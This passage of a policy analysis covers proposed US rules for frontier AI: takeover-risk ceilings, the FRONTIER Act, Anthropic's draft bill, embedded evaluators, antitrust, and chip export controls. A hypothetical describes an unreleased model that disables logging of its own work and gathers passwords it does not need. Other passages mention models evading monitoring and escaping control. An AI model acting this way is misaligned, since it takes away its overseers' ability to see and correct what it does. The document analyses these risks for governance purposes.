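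The group illustrates this with invented estimates. Assessors believe that AI would need 18 months at full speed to get from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if the government regulates risk well while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If r is the risk that each company adds in a month, the chance that nothing goes wrong in all 54 has to be 60%:

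(1 − r)^54 = 0.6, so r = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094.

That is just under 1% per company per month. By the same method, the full-speed risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5%, so the ceiling would require each company to cut its monthly risk by more than 60%.

The formula also shows that a monthly ceiling doesn't limit total risk, which grows with the number of companies and the number of months. If each company's risk is exactly 1% a month, three companies reach a total risk of 42% in 18 months. The total is 66% if there are six companies, or if safety work stretches the 18 months to three years. A rule meant to slow companies down could therefore allow more risk overall, because each extra month allows another 1% of risk per company. To keep the total for three companies at 40% over three years, the ceiling for each would have to be about 0.5% a month. A statute could also cap the whole industry's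 risk over the whole period, but it would then have to divide that total among the companies, including any that enter later.

Risk will probably also vary from month to month. The AI Futures Project expects less risk early on, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average. If each company added 0.25% a month for the first nine months, each could add 1.6% a month for the next nine and the total would still be 40%.

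A 40% chance of takeover would not ordinarily be acceptable, and the group calls its threshold "enormously high", far above the failure rate allowed in aviation. The figure depends on what the United States could achieve alone. The US government could lower the ceiling if China also regulated AI, or raise it if China sped up development. A court would find this hard to review because the permitted risk would depend partly on a forecast of Chinese policy.

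A law that caps the risk of an AI takeover would also have to define "takeover." The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a takeover would probably happen in many steps. A definition based on a late step, such as the death of more than a billion people, is clear, but by then governments may be unable to act. One based on an early step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to shut down the company's own data center, is more useful for prevention but vaguer and harder to agree on. Ideally, the group would set several ceilings, for harms ranging from catastrophe to extinction.

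### Combining the assessors' estimates

Under the proposal, the government would appoint several independent assessors with employee-level access to every frontier company. Each assessor would estimate each company's risk for a specific future period, and the official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates. The weights would be the same for all companies, so that an official could not favor a company by giving more weight to an assessor friendly to it.

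The method used to average risk estimates can decide whether a company meets a risk ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1% and three assessors estimate the company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The company would exceed the ceiling if the estimates were combined using the mean, which is about 1.2%, but not if they were combined using the median, which is 0.5%.

| Method | Combined estimate | Result |
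|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.23% | Above the ceiling |
| Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 0.88% | Below the ceiling |
| The middle estimate | 0.5% | Below the ceiling |

If assessors' risk estimates are averaged with equal weights, the most worried assessor could stop a company almost alone by reporting a very high number. Using the median prevents that, but it ignores a serious warning that only one assessor noticed. A legislature should choose the method before anyone has produced an estimate, since afterwards everyone will know which companies each method would stop.

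Experience would correct bad estimates only slowly. If three companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of a year without one is 0.99^36, or about 70%. If the true risk is 3%, three times the limit, the chance is still 33%. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the assessors were right, and a catastrophe would come too late for them to learn from it. Assessors could build better track records on smaller predictions, such as how often a model will evade its monitoring in the next quarter, and the government could adjust the weight it gives each assessor accordingly.

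### Best if done well, easiest to abuse

The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the ideal regime because it leaves companies free to find the cheapest way to become safer. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, slowing down would help somewhat, but withdrawing the model would help more. Unlike a compute share, a risk ceiling gives the company a particular reason to withdraw it, because the assessors would raise their risk estimate if the model stayed in use.

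Companies would also have a reason to switch to designs that need ten times as much compute but are easier to understand, to pay for constant monitoring of their own models, and to plan for training runs that produce more capable models than expected. A company with good evidence of safety could move faster. The group thinks this would shift the extra time to the later stages, where a fixed compute share provides too little time.

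Enforcing a risk ceiling, however, depends on an estimate that nobody can prove wrong. A government that wanted to punish a company could appoint pessimistic assessors or pressure assessors to raise their estimates, and the company would struggle to show bias. Companies would also press assessors to report low risks, and the group doubts that any institution can easily resist such pressure. A captured system could do more harm than having none if lawmakers relied on it instead of cruder rules that were harder to game.

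Even honest assessors would miss some effects. An estimate of one company's risk next month doesn't easily include the chance that a rival will steal or copy its model and use it carelessly. It also gives the company little reason to fund alignment research that might take years to succeed.

The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with simpler limits and introduce the ceiling once there are assessors whom both the government and the companies trust, which could take a while. The closest existing example of such an assessment is METR's report on the risks at several frontier companies, but it contains no numerical estimate of risk.

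## Who checks, who decides and who can order a stop

A waiting period and a risk ceiling both require someone who can see a company's records and someone with the power to act on them. Three American proposals from 2026 assign those jobs differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers judge a company's precautions and the commerce secretary can order a stop. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge can do so. Amodei's November principles would let the government block a training run as well as a release, even if no disaster is imminent.

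A hypothetical case shows where they differ. An outside evaluator at a large AI company discovers that an unreleased model has been switching off the logging of its own work and has collected passwords for systems it doesn't need. The model hasn't harmed anyone so far. The evaluator estimates a 1 in 50 chance that, in the next few months, it will carry out a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion.

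### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead the bill's sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as referred to two House committees. Trahan has since revised it, but the July text, US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out the design in detail. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Because a company must meet both conditions, a rich start-up with no sales would escape this duty, as it escapes SB 53's fines.

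The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That is an odd choice for the compute threshold, since reaching a given capability takes less compute each year.

The verifier decides whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If a model's anticipated benefits are worth $300 billion, and its only serious risk is a pandemic that kills a million people, the loss at the Department of Transportation's value per life is $13.7 trillion. The model passes as long as the probability of the pandemic is below

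$300 billion ÷ $13.7 trillion ≈ 2.2%.

The definition compares total benefits with total risk, while the negligence formula compares the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A sufficiently useful model could therefore pass even if a $1 million safeguard would halve its risk. The verifier would also have to estimate the model's benefits, which is an unusual task for a safety inspector.

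To get a license, a verifier would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it would keep them up to date. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would approve the plan and would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete. The verifier would also lose its license if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

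King, in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, prefers this arrangement to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the methods can change as models do. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expects verifiers to compete by improving their methods. But verifiers would also compete for clients, and a company might prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later failed.

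The threat of losing a license counters that pressure, and congressional auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent. Lawsuits would add little to these checks, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

In the invented case, the verifier would first have to decide whether the risk is imminent. If the risk isn't imminent but an earlier favorable report no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to send a new report to the company and the government. The company then has 21 days to tell the government what it intends to do. The bill fines a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file these papers, but its list of violations doesn't include rejecting the verifier's advice. The under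 secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and much of the verifier's influence would depend on those rules.

If the verifier considers the risk imminent, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it. The company normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip that step if the danger is too urgent. The order also covers later models that the company trains largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company could not avoid it by retraining under a new name. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring ten years in prison.

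The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) emphasizes that the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing. But the secretary's own department holds the hearing, and only after the order takes effect. A company that requests a hearing on the tenth day, the deadline, may wait until day 40 for a decision. A provisional order can last 45 days, and until the secretary issues a final order, courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore be shut down by mistake for six weeks without a judge looking at the evidence.

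A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes new findings. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. That test is easier for the government to meet than proving its case to the judge from the beginning.

### A judge's order in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has received such an order. In June 2026, after reports that users could override the safeguards on its new Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the model. The order set a 90-minute deadline, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order also covered a second model, Mythos 5, and foreigners inside the United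 States, so Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Access returned on July 1, nearly three weeks later.

Earlier in June, Anthropic published a framework under which a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compared this with the FAA's inspection of aircraft. By July the company was objecting to a Senate draft that would have given the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a Punchbowl report. Anthropic's own draft bill, made public on October 16, gives the final decision to a court. A spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the June framework, but Anthropic has an obvious reason to want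 a judge involved, because it had just been shut down at 90 minutes' notice.

Under the draft, evaluators register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. The companies may pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk must be large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53 and must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. That list omits nuclear and chemical weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

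Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce officials couldn't suspend the model themselves, even if they agreed with the evaluator. They would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and no other department or official could act instead. In the hypothetical case, a government lawyer would have to explain missing logs and stray passwords to a judge who may never have handled an AI case, while the company's experts offered an innocent explanation.

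Courts can act quickly. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day and, in urgent cases, before hearing from the other side. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days, after which the government would have to present real evidence. A bigger obstacle than delay is that the government has to make its case before anything stops, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it stop the model first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

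### Blocking a training run

Amodei's November principles would apply earlier, requiring companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would carry out what Amodei calls "rigorous, mandatory testing", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The government could then block a model that had reached a capability threshold but lacked matching safeguards.

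In the invented case, the agency could cite the missing logs as evidence that the company's monitoring doesn't work and refuse to let it train anything more capable, without having to show that a cyberattack was near. In practice the burden of proof would fall on the company, because it could not proceed until it had satisfied the agency. Amodei's outline leaves open how good the evidence must be and how the company could appeal.

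| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a stop | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three sources | A capability threshold reached without matching safeguards |
| Who orders it | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency |
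| Burden of proof | On the secretary, at a hearing after the order | On the Commerce Department, before the order | In effect on the company, before it trains or releases |
| Speed | Referral within 72 hours; the order takes effect on delivery | Report within 72 hours, then a court case | The block can come before training starts |
| Who pays the evaluator | The company hires the verifier; regulations would cover funding and conflicts of interest | The company may pay, but not according to the result | Open |

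### The dispute over "imminent"

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both allow a stop only if the danger is imminent, and supporters of that limit can point to the Fable 5 shutdown in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the executive branch should have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends public access to a model. It also argues that the finding should go to committees of Congress within 48 hours and that emergency orders should expire. These requirements would make it harder for officials to shut down a company because they dislike it or have misread a rumor.

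Requiring ongoing harm before the government can act makes sense for a product that is leaking customers' data, but with a model that might help someone release a virus, the government would have to wait until people were already sick.

Allowing a stop only when a catastrophe is imminent causes a milder form of the same problem. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, points out that officials would learn about many events they could do little about. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any loss of control over a model, even if no one was harmed. But the secretary could order a stop only if an event of catastrophic size was imminent. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this bill, but the secretary might well have had no power to stop the model responsible.

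The requirement works especially badly for recursive self-improvement. A company could hand most of its research to AI systems that its staff no longer understand, without a catastrophe being close on any particular day. By the time a catastrophe was close, the systems might be too capable to stop.

The word "imminent" may be less restrictive than it looks, though. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a "foreseeable and material risk" of a large incident. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist today, but the incident can be months away, so a 1-in-50 chance might qualify. The company's lawyers would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, since nearly every catastrophic risk that a verifier finds is already present.

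Courts have dealt with a similar question under the US hazardous waste law, which allows action against waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this excludes waste that was dangerous in the past but no longer is. Lower courts have generally required the threat to exist now, while accepting that the harm may come years later, as when chemicals seep towards a well. If Congress wants the same rule for AI, it should require a present danger and state that the harm may come later.

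Congress could also require stronger evidence for more drastic orders. A two-week hold on one training run does the company little harm, so an agency might need only a reasonable suspicion. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use does far more damage if the agency is wrong, so that order could require the full showing of imminent danger. Most of the proposals set one level of proof for everything from a brief hold to a complete shutdown.

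Both bills also try to rule out another order like the one in June, but the FRONTIER Act's wording has a gap. It makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model "on the ground that" the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited foreign access or some lesser security concern could argue that the clause doesn't apply. A narrower definition of "imminent" would leave more orders outside the protection that companies want.

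Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a stop, but only after an incident has occurred with a system that the company already offers to others. It would therefore not cover the invented case. Its maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is twice the FRONTIER Act's. The two bills also conflict, because under the FRONTIER Act no other law authorizes a stop on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to the act's procedure. If Congress passed both without a cross-reference, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that only the Commerce Department may issue one.

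### Evaluators inside the companies

All three designs depend on someone noticing the missing logs. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Such tests also show little about how well a company monitors its own models or responds to warnings.

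Amodei promised in September to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They could then check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12.

Amodei took the idea from banking. US bank regulators station examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal reports, question staff and follow problems from one year to the next. The examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see the bank's records, and obstructing an examination is a crime. National banks pay fees to their regulator, but the regulator hires the examiners and sets their pay, so a bank can't replace an examiner it finds too strict.

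Giving examiners access doesn't ensure that the problems they find get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not acted forcefully or quickly enough.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest any AI company has come to the banking model. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on AI risk. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require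 redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. A secret design feature might be what makes a model hard to monitor. Customer data would matter for auditing the AI Futures Project's compute floors, because the auditor has to confirm that outside customers are real. However, METR's access to internal data and interviews with staff let it estimate how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, which it could not have done by testing finished models.

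Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for its evaluators, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report.

Payment is also unsettled. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this alongside an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic's draft bill forbids payment that depends on the outcome, but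 a consulting firm with a valuable partnership to protect has a reason to be lenient even if its evaluation fee is fixed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, among them METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI says they meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz finds that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

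The size of the teams also limits them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice, while METR's six have to keep up with the company's internal documents and design their own evaluations at the same time. Krell regards the arrangement as a pilot.

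The FRONTIER Act would turn some of this access into a legal right. A verifier could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff, and the company could impose only reasonable security measures narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. A verifier that found the missing logs would also have to tell the government. Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluator's main recourse is publicity, and the company can decline to renew. The bill's rights would take time to arrive, however, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its license.

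### Who has the last word on an unclear term

Whichever agency Congress chose, judges would have the final say on much of what the statute means. For 40 years, under *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned a federal agency's requirement that herring boats carry outside observers and pay for them, which the agency estimated would cost up to $710 a day. The fishing companies argued that the law allowed the agency to put observers on the boats but not to make the owners pay for them.

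The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency just because the wording is ambiguous. They may still find the agency's view persuasive. The Court also recognized that Congress can let an agency decide, either by expressly authorizing it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, a judge checks only that the agency has stayed within its authority and given good reasons.

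The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification", so a court would probably respect sensible criteria. It has no such requirement for "imminent catastrophic risk". If the secretary suspended a model because of a danger nine months away, the court would defer to a reasonable finding about what the model could do, but it would decide for itself whether nine months is "impending". Adding one sentence to let the under secretary define the term by regulation would shift most of that decision to the agency.

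Vague wording can therefore give an agency more freedom than precise wording. "Reasonable precautions", the phrase from the Senate talks, is the kind of language the Court mentioned as a possible delegation. But an agency should not rely on vague words for its most drastic powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The power to block the next generation of AI models would probably qualify. A statute based on Amodei's November principles should state plainly that the agency may stop training.

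### Why companies can't simply agree on a pace

If Congress does nothing, the leading companies could try to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to limit output are among its main targets. Serious violations are crimes, and injured customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. By November, lawyers were advising AI companies on the subject, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

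Good intentions are a weak antitrust defense for competitors who agree to limit competition. An American society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to wait 60 days before using each new model would be making a similar argument if they defended the agreement on safety grounds.

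In 1969 the Justice Department also accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. They settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to conspire in this way. The alleged agreement would have harmed the public, while a pause in AI research might protect it, but a court would have to be persuaded of that difference, probably after years of litigation.

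Several steps carry less antitrust risk. Anthropic can wait 14 days on its own, because a decision made alone is not an agreement. Sharing security information or developing a common test, such as a corrected version of OpenAI's perplexity measure, is safer for companies than agreeing to stop at a particular score. Companies can also lobby together for a binding limit, since the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit competitors from jointly asking the government for a law. The employees made a request of that kind in their July letter.

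A company takes on more antitrust risk if it makes a slowdown conditional on what its competitors do. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had in effect offered on a call with investors to compete less hard if a rival did the same. An AI company that announces it will wait 60 days if its rivals do might attract similar scrutiny, although a safety proposal addressed to Congress looks very different from an offer to raise prices.

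Congress could solve the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a federal limit aren't conspiring. It could also exempt agreements that an agency has approved and supervises. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defense. An exemption for AI would need to be narrow, covering the length of a wait or the level of a threshold but not prices, customers or wages, because a few powerful companies that meet to set safety terms could easily make other agreements too.

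### What would happen to state laws

A federal law can also override, or preempt, state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Its sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Anthropic's draft covers the same three subjects. Technology groups want a single set of rules, while most Democrats resist weakening state safeguards.

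Amodei's November essay takes a different position from his company's October draft. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The two positions are compatible only if the federal rules replace a few matching state duties and leave the rest in place.

The FRONTIER Act preserves laws that apply to everyone, so Bonta could still pursue his nuisance claim against OpenAI. The subjects it forbids states to regulate don't include compute limits or orders to shut a model down, so California could argue that the powers Newsom recommends would survive. But the bill does bar states from requiring outside certification to train or release a model, so developers would answer that a state shutdown order based on an auditor's report is really a rule about audits. A state's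 compute cap would be more likely to survive if it were based on compute records that the state's own inspectors can check.

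## Legal duties on chip makers and cloud companies

A regulator can check an AI company's compute records against those of the companies that supplied the compute. Suppose a law lets a developer use 5% of its chips to build better models. The developer declares 400,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for this, but it also has 100,000 undeclared chips working on its next model. The true share is 120,000 out of 500,000, or 24%. An evaluator inside the company might never learn of the extra chips, but whoever sold or rented them out would have billing records.

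### Why suppliers attract lawmakers

A handful of companies supply most of the world's AI compute. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market. Analysts in 2024 and 2025 usually put its share of data center sales at 80% or more, though those estimates largely leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 29% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

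Officials can also count chips much more easily than algorithms or researchers' ideas. Each chip has a serial number, a buyer and a delivery date. The supplier can refuse to deliver it before the buyer has trained anything.

So far, the US government has used these advantages almost entirely for export policy. The duties described below mostly exist to keep advanced chips from China, and an American developer with a poor safety record can still buy as many chips as it can afford. The duties are relevant here mainly as evidence of what the government can require suppliers to do.

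### Refusing a sale

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on the applications, and its policy can change quickly. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, and that Trump said the United States would receive 25%. Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

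Requiring a license to ship chips does not restrict renting them out. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it was not allowed to import. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license to send chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center gives a company based in China, or in one of about 20 other places, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

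That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

so the limit is about 750 chips, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the base model for R1, on chips with similar arithmetic speed. At the limit, the same job would take about five months. The rule would slow a project of that size without making it impossible.

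The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the license requirement also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer. Data centers that were already renting to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

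The rule sets a precise threshold, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that it never defines "remote access". The rule also doesn't define how much computing power is "significant" enough to require an existing data center to apply, though BIS seems to mean the same 12 million.

The larger doubt is whether BIS had the authority to issue the rule. It had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then issued the rule without it. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether the export statute covers services as well as shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia says it supports legislation giving the rule explicit authority.

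Congress may soon supply some of it. The annual defense bill now includes three chip measures, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on December 4:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions on remote access.
- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, with US controls to follow if negotiations fail to produce matching ones.
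- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve their inclusion, did so on December 3. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The Overwatch Act sets a second, lower level of chip performance above which exporters need a license. Congress could block a license by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need enough votes to override a veto to stop a sale the president wanted.

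### Knowing the customer

A cloud company learns more about its customers than a chip maker does, because it keeps running the chips after the sale. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used this. It covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed. At full speed, such a cluster reaches the bill's training threshold of 10^26 operations in

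10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take 29.

Before renting out enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The shutdown requirement would have given the state a way to stop a developer that ignored an order. The maximum fine for an operator's first violation would have been only $50,000.

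In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a federal version that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it. Because the rule would not have covered American customers, it could not have helped enforce a limit on American developers.

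The case for a broader duty comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues. They describe four jobs for compute providers: securing models and hardware, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against those who break them. They argue that providers already collect much of the necessary information for billing and maintenance. A provider that knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long can calculate the most training the customer could have done. For 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 60 days of rental comes to at most

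20,000 × 10^15 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

The customer may have used only 40% of that, or spent the time answering users' requests. So the figure is good evidence that a small customer is below a threshold, but weak evidence that a large one is above it. It is also unreliable if the customer splits the work between two providers that don't compare records, so a regulator would have to collect the reports in one place.

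### Knowing where the chips are

Smugglers usually ship chips legally to a shell company in a third country, relabel them and send them on to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald describes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The shell company then disappears. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

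Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsor the Chip Security Act in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March. The text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the defense bill on June 28, would let exporters comply through on-site audits, declarations by a trusted company that controls the chips, signals that reveal a chip's location, or another method that the commerce secretary finds convincing. Eastland reports that the three chip bills have changed very little in the final negotiations, though the wording could still differ from the June text.

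| Step in the June text | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending security mechanisms | 210 days |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required on exported chips | 1 year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years |
| Last date to require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment |

If Trump signs the bill this month, exported chips might not need a mechanism until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not come until the end of 2030. The original 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement.

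The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometers away. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

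Artificial delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, which weakens CSIS's objection that a government that controls its own networks could use them to fool such a system. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, smugglers would have to copy its secret key to a machine in Singapore, which is harder. CSIS's stronger objection is that a chip may fail to respond because it is switched off or because its data center has no outside connection. Cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so audits would have to cover those cases.

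Cost is a weak objection to the signal method. CSIS puts the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

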